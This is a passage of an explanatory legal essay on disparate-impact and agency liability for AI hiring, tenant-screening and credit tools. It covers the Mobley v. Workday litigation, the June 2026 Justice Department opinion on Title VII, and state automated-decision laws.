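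The same ruling let Hughes pursue a disability claim based on proxies for illness, such as medical leave or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery. The applicant whose cancer treatment left a gap in their résumé is in a very similar position. Lin had not given the plaintiffs permission to add Rowe's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans or a theory that Workday was liable as an ordinary employer because it used the tools to hire its own staff, so she threw out both.

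### What the plaintiffs can see

A discrimination claim based on group statistics needs selection rates. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who was handling evidence disputes, made the data behind those rates much harder to obtain. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes three parts of her order.

Beeler first ruled that Workday did not have to hand over the results of its own bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and she accepted that it covered the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests were done to get legal advice rather than for business, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator. Workday had advertised in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias, but Beeler held that it did not give up the privilege by mentioning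 the tests outside the lawsuit.

Beeler then ruled that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, although that data sits on Workday's systems. A party has to produce only what it possesses or controls. Workday's standard contract provides that each customer owns its content, according to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026). The contract lets Workday disclose the data under a court order. Lin had mentioned that exception a year earlier, when she predicted that Workday could probably find the people to notify. Beeler decided that the exception did not amount to control, because Workday had no right to get the data from customers on demand. Some of the customers that the plaintiffs had subpoenaed said the plaintiffs should ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to sort this out together.

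The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's reports on its own workforce, including the EEO-1, an annual count of employees by job category, race and sex. Beeler reasoned that Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers, so the reports bear on whether it knew about possible disparities. The reports are a poor substitute for applicant data because they count the people Workday employs, not the people its software turned away, and the EEO-1 does not record age. Beeler also relied on the theory that Workday was liable as an ordinary employer, which Lin struck from the case three weeks later.

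The order affects both disparate-impact and disparate-treatment claims. A disparate-impact plaintiff who cannot get the figures from the developer has to collect them from the deployers, each of which has its own lawyers and reasons to resist. For disparate treatment, bias tests are among the most likely places to find evidence that a developer knew its model gave lower scores to people with Black-sounding names. Lin's invitation to restore the intent claims is less useful if the plaintiffs cannot see those tests.

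According to a reading of the decision summarized by PYMNTS, a business news site, a company could lose the privilege by running the tests mainly for business purposes, handing them to outside consultants or sharing the results with third parties. The data underlying a test also remains open to discovery if the plaintiff can find someone who controls it. A company that wants to keep the privilege has a reason not to let its engineers use the results to improve the product, and it would probably have to give up the privilege to cite favorable results in its defense.

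### The fight over class treatment

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, with nationwide classes alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. The plaintiffs say Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce old biases, and Workday denies it. BIN reports application and offer totals from the plaintiffs' motion, but these measure the size of the platform and do not show a gap between groups.

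Workday responded with two filings on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One opposes the classes, and the other asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions. It says the plaintiffs are challenging three features: Candidate Skills Match, Fetch and a scoring tool called Spotlight. It also says that two companies built these features with different training data, and that each customer configures them for itself. On that view, the case is more like *Dukes*, with its thousands of managers, than a case about one biased test.

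Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI assessed the overwhelming majority of people in the collective. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data they obtained does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin has not ruled on these assertions. If they are accurate, the 15,000 plaintiffs have no selection rates by age. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age, as a judge had allowed in a case against Google, but the résumés that contain them belong to Workday's customers.

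Workday also argues that the plaintiffs' own declarations suggest the challenged features made no difference, since they describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections have mostly been rejected, so their experiences would look alike whether or not the software was biased.

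Comparing employers that used a feature with those that did not could still help either side. Suppose an employer advanced 38% of white and 33% of Black applicants before it switched on a scoring feature, and 40% and 30% afterward. If similar employers that left the feature off saw no change in their gap over the same period, the feature probably widened this employer's gap from five points to ten. Workday acknowledged in 2025 that it can see which customers have enabled its AI features, but the selection rates would have to come from the customers.

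Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. Before certifying a class, a court must also be satisfied with the lawyers who will represent it. In January 2026, Lin said the evidence indicated that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates against anyone, and no appeals court has reviewed the agent theory in this case.

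### Tenant-screening companies

The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to refuse to rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of a protected trait. The provision does not specify who must commit the act, so a plaintiff suing a screening company does not need to show that it was the landlord's agent, but does need to show that it made the home unavailable. Two courts reached different results on that question at different stages of litigation.

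Mary Louis, the Black renter with a housing voucher, sued SafeRent in Massachusetts in 2022. The landlord's management company had rejected her and then told her it could not override the screening result. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions and that the Act did not cover a company that only supplied a score. The Justice Department and HUD disagreed in a court filing. In July 2023, Judge Angel Kelley let the disparate-impact claims under the Act go ahead.

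SafeRent settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the agreement in November 2024. The company paid about $2.3 million, including the lawyers' fees. It also agreed that for five years it would not give landlords scores for applicants with vouchers in the kind of screening Louis had faced, unless an independent expert accepted by both sides had validated the score. A landlord could not have agreed to that on behalf of other landlords, which is one practical advantage of suing the developer. Because the case settled, it produced no final ruling on who is liable.

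The case against CoreLogic went to trial. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her apartment in Connecticut after an accident left him unable to speak or care for himself. The landlord's staff screened him with CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's criminal-record screening product, and turned him down after it reported a disqualifying record. That record was a shoplifting charge that had not led to a conviction. Arroyo and a fair housing group sued CoreLogic, arguing among other things that screening out people with criminal records disproportionately excludes Black and Latino applicants.

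Judge Vanessa Bryant allowed the case to proceed in 2019, reasoning that the Act could reach a company whose product effectively made the landlord's decision. After hearing the evidence, she ruled for CoreLogic on the fair housing claims in 2023. She found that CoreLogic had not made the apartment unavailable, because the landlord chose which kinds of offense to look for and how far back to search, and decided what to do with the result. Arroyo won only on a narrower claim under the credit reporting law, about access to her son's file. The plaintiffs appealed to the Second Circuit, so Bryant's ruling may not be final.

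A difference between the products helps reconcile the two outcomes. CoreLogic's product applied filters that the landlord had set, while SafeRent's model turned an applicant's history into a score by a method that landlords did not choose and could not see. Lin drew a similar distinction between Workday and a spreadsheet, though she was interpreting different statutes.

### General-purpose models

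The distinction is hardest to apply when the developer didn't build its product for hiring. Suppose the employer in the résumé example replaces its specialized product with a general-purpose language model, and sends the model each résumé with a prompt that one of its recruiters wrote. Is the company that supplies the model the employer's agent?

Much depends on the prompt. If it asks whether the applicant has a nursing license and two years of hospital experience, the employer has set the criteria and the model mostly checks them. That is like Lin's spreadsheet, although a model that misreads foreign licenses more often than American ones would introduce a disparity of its own. If the prompt only asks for a score from 0 to 100, the employer has set almost no criteria, and how much a degree or a career break counts depends on patterns the developer trained into the model.

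| What the employer uses | Who decides what counts in an applicant's favor | Is the supplier likely to be an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that filters by birth date | Employer | No, according to Lin |
| Language model that checks the employer's list of requirements | Mostly the employer | Probably not |
| Language model that scores applicants on a one-line prompt | Mostly the model | Unsettled |
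| Résumé-screening product built on another company's language model | The product's maker and the model | The product's maker probably is; the model's supplier is less likely to be |
| Service that recommends and rejects applicants, as Mobley describes Workday's | Mostly the supplier | Yes, if the allegations are true |

Lin gives the best argument for treating the supplier in the third row as an agent. She asked what function the employer had delegated and thought it irrelevant that software performed it. An employer that lets a model choose whom to interview has delegated a core part of hiring, however the prompt is worded.

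It can be hard to say to whom the employer delegated the hiring decision. In ordinary agency law, both sides must agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under its control. Workday advertised that its software could advance or reject candidates, and employers bought it for that purpose. But the supplier of a general-purpose model may not know that a customer is screening applicants with it, and its terms may forbid that use. A court could reasonably find that the employer made the decision itself, using an unusually capable tool.

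Lin's concern about leaving victims without a remedy is also weaker here. Her example was a vendor that discriminated on purpose without the employers' knowledge. In a disparate-impact claim, the employer's ignorance is no defense, so the applicant can already sue the company that wrote the prompt. If a supplier deliberately trained its model to mark down Black applicants, the case would resemble her example, and the argument for allowing a suit against the supplier would be much stronger.

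For those reasons, courts will probably hesitate to treat the supplier of a general-purpose model as an employer's agent merely because the employer used the model to hire. A supplier that sells a hiring assistant, or helps an employer set up its screening, would be in roughly Workday's position. The answer could differ in California, where *Raines* left open how much the employer's control matters.

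Being unable to sue the supplier may hurt the applicant less than it would hurt Mobley. The employer would have the prompt, résumés, scores and outcomes, which are all the records needed to calculate selection rates. If the supplier still offers the same version of the model to the public, the applicant's expert could also buy access and run the counterfactual test without the supplier's help. The applicant would lose the chance to bring a class action for everyone the model had screened, but that class would be hard to certify anyway because each employer would have used a different prompt.

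## Is liability without proof of intent still lawful?

A rejected applicant can still bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VII, but the Justice Department now argues that the Constitution does not allow such claims in their usual form. The argument predates AI hiring software and grew out of a dispute over fire department promotions.

### The firefighters' exam in New Haven

In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, held exams to choose new fire lieutenants and captains. On the lieutenants' exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black candidates, an impact ratio of about 0.54. There were eight openings, and the ten candidates eligible to fill them were all white. City officials threw out the results because they feared that Black firefighters would bring a disparate-impact suit. A group of mostly white firefighters who had done well on the exams then sued the city.

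In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for firefighters who sued New Haven for discarding the results of promotion exams. The city had discarded the scores because of the race of the people who did best, which the Court held was disparate treatment. Fear of a disparate-impact suit could excuse that decision only if the city had strong evidence that it would lose such a suit, and the city lacked that evidence. The majority decided the case under Title VII and left the constitutional question open.

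Justice Antonin Scalia joined the majority but wrote separately that the Court had only put off "the evil day" when it would have to decide whether impact liability is constitutional. He reasoned that the federal government may not discriminate by race, so it may not pass laws that make private employers do so. He thought impact liability often does this by requiring employers to study the racial results of their policies and make decisions because of those results.

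The résumé model shows when this argument is strong. Suppose the employer notices the impact ratio of 0.75 and switches to the model that advances 38% of white and 35% of Black applicants. Nobody considered any individual's race, but the employer made the switch because of its effect on racial groups, which is close to how *Feeney* defined discriminatory purpose. The new model also rejects some white applicants whom the old one would have advanced. The argument is weaker if the employer instead checks whether its model predicts job performance, or drops a requirement that measures nothing relevant to the job. *Ricci* also shows that Title VII already protects people from an employer that overreacts to a disparity.

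### Inclusive Communities and Callais

In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, again five to four. A Dallas nonprofit alleged that a state agency had awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that impact liability lets plaintiffs counteract "unconscious prejudices and disguised animus" that are hard to prove as disparate treatment.

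Kennedy also worried that defendants would adopt racial quotas to protect themselves and wrote that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. He therefore required plaintiffs to show that a particular policy caused the disparity and told courts to give defendants leeway to explain the valid interests their policies serve. The nonprofit later lost in the trial court because it had not linked the disparity to a specific policy.

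*Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) went further under a different statute, the Voting Rights Act. After the Supreme Court required proof of intent, Congress amended Section 2 of the Act in 1982 to cover voting rules with discriminatory results. In *Callais*, a dispute over Louisiana's congressional districts, the Court held that Section 2 applies only when the circumstances support "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred". A plaintiff who alleges that a map dilutes a racial group's votes must also offer another map that achieves all the state's legitimate aims just as well. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan compared this burden to having to prove discriminatory intent.

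The ruling does not interpret Title VII, but it matters to job applicants because the Court tied liability to intent even though Congress had expressly written a results test into Section 2.

### The Justice Department's opinion

In February 2026, EEOC Chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. The Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, answered on June 9 that they were not. Assistant Attorney General T. Elliot Gaiser and a deputy, Joshua Craddock, signed the opinion.

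Gaiser and Craddock objected that the EEOC's reading allows liability for unequal effects regardless of the employer's likely intent. They did not conclude that the provisions are void, but proposed a narrower reading in which impact is a tool "to smoke out intentional discrimination". The phrase comes from Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, where he raised the idea as a possible defense of the statute. He doubted that it fit, because Title VII does not excuse an employer merely for having no racial motive.

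The narrower reading depends on three limits, the most important of which concerns business necessity. An employer would have to show only that its practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high school diploma requirements would be presumed to be job-related, and only a practice with no plausible connection to the job could create liability.

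The résumé model would almost certainly meet that standard. The employer could say that a model trained on past employees' records is a sensible way to sort 10,000 applications, and would not need a study showing that the scores predict performance. Gaiser and Craddock consider the EEOC's rules on such studies unlawful and complain that one type has 34 "essential" documentation requirements. A penalty for Black-sounding names would be harder to defend, since a name has no plausible connection to job performance, but the applicant would have to persuade a court to consider that penalty separately from the rest of the model.

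Under the limit on causation, a plaintiff must show that the challenged practice itself produced the gap, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices, and the complaint must contain facts that make this plausible. Judge Lin let Derek Mobley's claim proceed partly on his record of more than 100 rejections, but a judge who followed the opinion might have wanted more.

This limit would also hurt the applicant who faced three screening models in a row, each with an impact ratio of at least 0.90. Gaiser and Craddock stress that a plaintiff must identify a specific practice, but they do not discuss the exception Congress added for processes whose parts a plaintiff cannot separate. If a certificate explained the gap, the employer could blame an outside factor, unequal access to training, although Duke Power's similar argument about unequal schools failed in *Griggs*.

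Under the limit on alternatives, every plaintiff must prove that another practice would serve the employer equally well and produce a smaller gap. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer wins. The fairer model described earlier would probably fail this test, because it advances more unsuitable people and the employer could point to the cost of interviewing them.

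The applicant would need an alternative that more closely matches the current model. Suppose an expert finds a model that advances the same total of 3,500 people, including the same 2,700 capable ones, but selects 1,820 white and 1,680 Black applicants. Its impact ratio is 0.92, and the employer loses nothing by using it. Gaiser and Craddock accept that refusing such an alternative can support a strong inference of intent.

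However, the opinion also treats race-neutral actions as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. An employer that adopted the new model because of its smaller gap might therefore be discriminating against white applicants, while refusing the model would be evidence of discrimination against Black applicants. The opinion does not explain how an employer could avoid both accusations.

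| Why the model advances 40% of white and 30% of Black applicants | Usual reading of Title VII | The June 2026 opinion's reading |
|---|---|---|
| It rewards a certificate that predicts performance | Employer wins unless the applicant proves a good alternative | Employer wins unless the applicant proves an alternative with no downside |
| It rewards a certificate that nobody has shown to matter | Applicant probably wins | Employer probably wins, because a credential like this is presumptively job-related |
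| It marks down Black-sounding names, and nobody knows | Applicant probably wins | Applicant might win by isolating the penalty |
| Someone chose it to keep out Black applicants | Applicant wins with proof of that purpose | Applicant wins with proof of that purpose |

Gaiser and Craddock add that disparate-impact claims must protect white and male workers as much as other workers. Some recent audits found that language models slightly favored Black candidates' names. A white applicant rejected by such a model could therefore bring the same kind of claim, subject to the same limits.

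### Back toward McCleskey

If courts adopted this reading, the 40% and 30% figures would matter only as evidence of intent, as the Baldus study did in McCleskey's case. The applicant would still be better off than McCleskey, because Gaiser and Craddock would require only a "significant likelihood" of intentional discrimination, not the "exceptionally clear proof" Powell demanded, and the employer would still have to offer a reason for its practice. Gaiser and Craddock also accept that statistics can support a pattern-or-practice case, as in *Teamsters*.

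These advantages may not help much when the decision-maker is a model. Looking for hidden intent makes sense when somebody may be concealing a motive, such as a manager who insists on a pointless requirement. But a model can learn an equally pointless penalty from old hiring records without anybody intending it. Under the opinion's approach, the employer could rebut the inference of intent by showing that the penalty arose this way, so the reading would give the least protection against the kind of bias that machine learning most easily produces.

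This reading is also hard to reconcile with the Court's reasons for requiring proof of purpose under the Constitution. *Davis* and *McCleskey* both left legislatures to decide how to respond to unequal effects, and Congress did so for employment in 1991. If Gaiser and Craddock are right, the Constitution sharply limits a choice that the Court said belonged to legislatures.

### The case against the opinion

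Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson answered the opinion in an essay for Texas Law Review Online. The essay's abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that Title VII's text does not require racial proportionality, that Gaiser and Craddock offer no evidence that disparate impact doctrine forces employers to discriminate, and that the doctrine does not conflict with equal protection.

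The 1991 Act's wording supports them on several points. It requires the employer to "demonstrate" that its practice is job-related and defines that word to include the burden of persuasion. A presumption that most tests are job-related shifts much of that burden to the applicant. The Act also lets a plaintiff win if the employer either fails to justify its practice or refuses a suitable alternative, but Gaiser and Craddock require proof of an alternative in every case.

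Congress also said it was writing the *Griggs* idea of business necessity into law, as it stood before *Wards Cove*. The test in *Wards Cove* was whether a practice served the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way". "Rational, convenient, or helpful" is even easier to meet than that test, which Congress rejected. Courts may adopt a strained reading of a statute to avoid a constitutional problem, but only if the text reasonably allows it. I doubt that this text does, although supporters of the opinion will reply that the Court gave Section 2 a similar reading in *Callais*.

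*Griggs* itself is another obstacle for the opinion, because Duke Power lost even though the lower courts had found that it had no racial purpose. The opinion's list of presumptively job-related requirements also includes both kinds that the company lost over. Gaiser and Craddock answer that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since Duke Power had segregated jobs and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. Historians have criticized the trial judge's finding for such reasons, but the Supreme Court did not overturn it. Chief Justice Burger wrote that good intent "does not redeem" procedures that work as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups.

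### Whom the opinion binds

*DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) points out that courts do not have to follow the opinion, because Supreme Court precedent and federal statutes still bind them. Lawyers disagree about which agencies the opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes it as binding only the EEOC, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding all federal agencies.

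The opinion could still affect private suits indirectly. Title VII gives a defense to an employer that relied in good faith on a written interpretation by the EEOC. The Justice Department's opinion does not qualify, but if the EEOC formally adopted the same reading, employers could try to use that defense against private plaintiffs too.

No court appears to have adopted or rejected the opinion's reading since June. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects employers to use the opinion's arguments in court (*DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). A post welcoming the opinion on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), predicts that the issue will reach the courts another way, when the EEOC sues companies that made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate impact suits and the companies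 invoke the disparate impact rule in their defense.

*Mobley v. Workday* could test this argument, since the plaintiffs allege disparate impact by race and sex. Their age claims are less vulnerable to it. Gaiser and Craddock expressly exclude age claims from it because the Supreme Court does not treat age as a suspect classification, as it does race. The same reasoning would seem to protect disability claims.

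### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Justice Department says its June 2026 opinion helps carry out that order.

The EEOC had already acted on it. According to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*, the agency's withdrawal from disparate-impact claims took effect on September 30, 2025. It closed pending charges that rested only on that theory. Mondaq's *Disparate Impact Divergent Paths* reports that the agency has also committed not to start or continue litigation over such claims. Applicants must still file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but they can no longer expect it to investigate an impact claim. That is a serious loss in an AI case because the agency can demand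 records that a rejected applicant cannot see.

Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has also sent its planned withdrawal of the hiring guidelines to the White House for review. By contrast, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

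### Sandoval and organizations that take federal money

The retreat matters most under Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal money, because private plaintiffs have been unable to sue under it over unintended effects since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). Alabama had made English its official language and gave its driver's license exam only in English, so Martha Sandoval sued on behalf of people who could not take the exam. She relied on a Justice Department regulation that barred recipients of federal money from using methods with a discriminatory effect, and the lower courts ruled for her.

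The Supreme Court reversed, five to four. Justice Scalia wrote that the regulation went further than Title VI itself, and that Congress had not given private individuals a right to enforce the regulation, which left enforcement to the government.

The government has now given up much of that role. The Justice Department dropped its disparate-impact regulation in December 2025, though unequal effects can still serve as evidence of intent (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*). The Transportation Department limited its own Title VI rules to intentional discrimination on June 10, 2026 (HR Law Watch, *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*, 2026), and the Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

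A state university might score applications with a model that marks down Black applicants without anybody intending it. Title VII does not cover student admissions. Before July, a rejected applicant could have complained to the Education Department, which could have investigated the effect under its own rules. Now the applicant must prove discriminatory purpose under both Title VI and the Constitution, so *McCleskey* and *Davis* have their greatest practical force in cases like this.

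### Housing and credit

Housing claims still rest on *Inclusive Communities*. In September 2025, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) decided to prioritize claims of intentional discrimination, according to *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), by the National Apartment Association, a landlords' trade group. In January 2026, HUD proposed repealing its disparate impact regulations. The comment period ended on February 13, and HUD does not seem to have issued a final rule.

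Two days before HUD published that proposal, the Supreme Court declined to review a Second Circuit ruling that let disparate-impact claims over mortgage lending proceed (Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026)). The denial sets no precedent, but the Court passed up a chance to narrow these claims.

Credit applicants are in a weaker position, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule against disparate-impact liability is already in force. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in May 2026 to set it aside, but they did not ask the judge to suspend it while the case is pending. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), briefing will run until January 12, 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal.

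That dispute depends on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Title VII and the age statute mention practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a person's status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable. The Supreme Court relied on such phrases when it accepted disparate-impact claims under the age and housing statutes. The credit statute has no similar phrase. In *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the credit statute covers only intentional discrimination. It wrote this opinion for the Federal Trade Commission three days after the Title VII opinion.

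The Fifth Circuit had a chance to consider the question in August 2026, when it upheld a ruling for a credit union on an impact claim. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026), the court found that the trial judge had not abused their discretion. The Chamber had requested a broader holding, that the Act does not allow impact claims at all.

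### The school admissions case before the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court may soon say more about the link between group disparities and intent. In October 2026, it agreed to hear a lawsuit over four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, described in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026). The district changed its admissions policy to consider poverty at applicants' current schools, and the share of Asian American students fell. A parents' group says the district designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino students. The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students were still not underrepresented relative to the applicant pool.

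The question is whether people who say a neutral policy targeted them must show that it disproportionately harmed their group. McCleskey had the opposite problem, a large disparity but no other proof of discriminatory purpose. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests the ruling could also affect employment law.

The parents' case could matter to an employer that changes its screening model. If the change lowers the white selection rate from 40% to 38% and raises the Black rate from 30% to 35%, white applicants still pass more often. Under the lower courts' approach, a white applicant who sued over the change would struggle to show disproportionate harm. If the parents win, courts might no longer reject such a claim on that basis, and the employer's reason for changing the model would matter more.

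## Which states let a claim rest on outcomes, and which require intent?

In *McCleskey*, Justice Powell suggested that legislatures were better placed than courts to respond to statistics about sentencing. Kentucky passed a law in response in 1998 and North Carolina did in 2009, but both laws covered only death penalty cases, and North Carolina repealed its law four years later. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 covers every kind of criminal case. Powell had called apparent disparities in sentencing "an inevitable part of our criminal justice system". The California legislature set out to "reject the conclusion" that racial disparities are inevitable, according to the Committee on Revision of the Penal Code's *Staff Memorandum 2025-08* (2025).

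### What a California defendant has to show

The Act forbids the state to seek or obtain a conviction or sentence on the basis of race, ethnicity or national origin. A defendant must show that a violation more likely than not occurred, but does not have to prove intentional discrimination. The defendant can do this either by pointing to biased words or conduct by someone involved in the case, such as a juror or police officer, or by comparing outcomes.

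A defendant who challenges a sentence by comparing it with others must show that it is more severe than those of similarly situated people convicted of the same offense. The defendant must also show that courts in the same county have imposed severe sentences more often on people of the defendant's race, or in cases with victims of a particular race. A similar rule covers charges and convictions.

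The provision on victims closely fits McCleskey's argument. Under a law like this, he would not have had to show that any juror or prosecutor acted because of race. But the Baldus study covered all of Georgia, and he would have needed figures for Fulton County, which had far fewer cases. The small number of cases would be less of an obstacle under the Act, because a court may consider statistical significance but need not require it. Georgia could have responded with race-neutral reasons, which a 2022 amendment requires courts to consider (First District Appellate Project, 2022).

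This design also addresses Powell's concern that one study would be enough to win every similar case. Group statistics replace proof of purpose, but each defendant must still show that they were treated worse than comparable people.

Defendants also get earlier access to evidence than most civil plaintiffs do. In *Young v. Superior Court* (2022), a state appeals court held that a defendant can obtain the prosecution's records by giving a plausible factual basis for thinking a violation might have occurred.

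The relief depends on the stage of the case. Before judgment, a judge can declare a mistrial, dismiss an allegation that would lengthen the sentence, or reduce a charge. After judgment, the judge can throw out the conviction or sentence and order new proceedings, or reduce the conviction to a lesser offense. Once a court finds a violation, the defendant can no longer receive the death penalty. The California Office of the State Public Defender (2024) explains that the same 2022 amendment, the California Legislature's *CA AB256*, extended the law to people sentenced before 2021.

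### How courts have applied the Act

Statistical evidence had its clearest success in Contra Costa County. The Stanford Center for Racial Justice (2025) reports that four Black defendants showed that prosecutors there disproportionately charged Black people with gang murder. The judge dismissed the "special circumstance" charges, which expose a defendant to death or life in prison without parole. The judge later dismissed all the gang-related special allegations because police officers in the same case had exchanged racist text messages.

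In *Mosby v. Superior Court*, a 2024 appeal over the Riverside County district attorney's decision to seek the death penalty, the appeals court held that statistics on racial disparities alone were not enough to get a hearing. Mosby also needed examples of non-minority defendants who had done similar things and faced lesser charges. He had supplied them, so the court ordered a hearing.

The Act could help someone whose sentence depended partly on a risk score. If Black defendants in a county received longer sentences than similar defendants of other races, a Black defendant there could rely on that pattern without proving what the developer or the judge intended. But the Act covers convictions and sentences, so it probably does not cover a risk score used only to set bail. It also gives no claim for damages against the developer, and no claim of any kind to a rejected job applicant, tenant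 or borrower.

### State laws on automated decisions

Those people have to rely on state civil rights laws and newer AI laws, which overlap. A law that imposes many duties on companies may not give a rejected applicant the right to sue.

| Law | Can an unjustified group disparity be enough? | Can a rejected applicant sue? | What it means for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California employment regulations (October 2025) | Yes | Yes | Liable if they act as the employer's agent |
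| New Jersey disparate-impact rules (December 2025) | Yes | Yes | No duties specific to developers |
| Illinois Public Act 103-0804 (January 2026) | Probably | Yes | No duties specific to developers |
| Connecticut SB 5 (October 2026) | Yes, under older state law | Yes, under older state law | Must give deployers information |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (January 2027) | Depends on older state law | Only under older state law | Must document products; may share liability |
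| Texas AI law (January 2026) | No | No | Must not build AI with intent to discriminate |

California has the most detailed rules for hiring. Its employment statute already allowed impact claims, and *Raines* had made some outside businesses directly liable as agents. The state's Civil Rights Council then wrote regulations applying the statute to automated decision systems. Their definition of an agent includes someone who performs a traditional employer function, such as screening applicants, even through software. They define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected trait, which fits the résumé model's use of Black-sounding names.

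The regulations treat evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant to a claim or a defense. This gives companies less reason to avoid testing their models for fear of the results. Employers must also keep data from these systems for four years, so an applicant has a better chance of obtaining selection rates.

New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights has rules that set out the disparate-impact standard for employment, housing, credit, contracting and businesses open to the public. A defendant must justify a practice that falls more heavily on a protected group, and the justification fails if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same interest. In January 2025 guidance, the Division added that an organization can be liable for a tool it did not build and does not understand. The rules may matter most to people refused credit, because it is unsettled whether federal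 law still lets them bring disparate-impact claims.

The Illinois law forbids employers to use AI that "has the effect of" subjecting employees to discrimination in recruitment, hiring and other decisions. It separately forbids using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected class. The wording about effects suggests that an applicant need not prove intent. However, the provision refers to "employees" even though it covers recruitment, which leaves some doubt about whether applicants are protected. It also has no rule on when an employer may justify an unequal effect. A court could fill that gap by borrowing the business necessity defense from Title VII.

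If the résumé model learned from data to deduct points for certain ZIP codes, an employer could argue under the ZIP code rule that nobody used them as a proxy for race. An applicant could reply that the model used them that way and the employer used the model. The applicant might not need to win that argument, because the ban on discriminatory effects also covers the deduction if it lowers the selection rate of Black applicants.

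Connecticut did not change its standard of proof. Its anti-discrimination law already allowed impact claims, and since October 1, 2026, an employer cannot argue in its defense that an automated system made the decision. According to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), employers must also disclose in their legal notices of mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. More detailed disclosures about automated hiring tools will be required from October 2027. Developers must give deployers enough information to comply, but an applicant still has to prove discrimination under the older law.

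Applicants in California, Illinois and Connecticut normally have to complain to the state's civil rights agency before they sue, but in New Jersey they can go straight to court.

### Colorado's retreat

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and focuses on notices, records and human review.

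The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires developers to tell deployers what a product is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and what its known limits are. These duties cover systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education, insurance, health care and public services. When such a system contributes to a rejection, the deployer must explain its role within 30 days. The applicant can then ask for the product's name, version and developer, the categories of personal data it used and, to the extent commercially reasonable, a human review of the decision.

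This information would help the applicant scored by the résumé model, who might otherwise never learn that software was used or which version to test. It does not include the 40% and 30% figures, and the deployer can withhold trade secrets as long as it tells the applicant it is doing so. If the deployer ignores the request, the applicant cannot sue. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix a violation.

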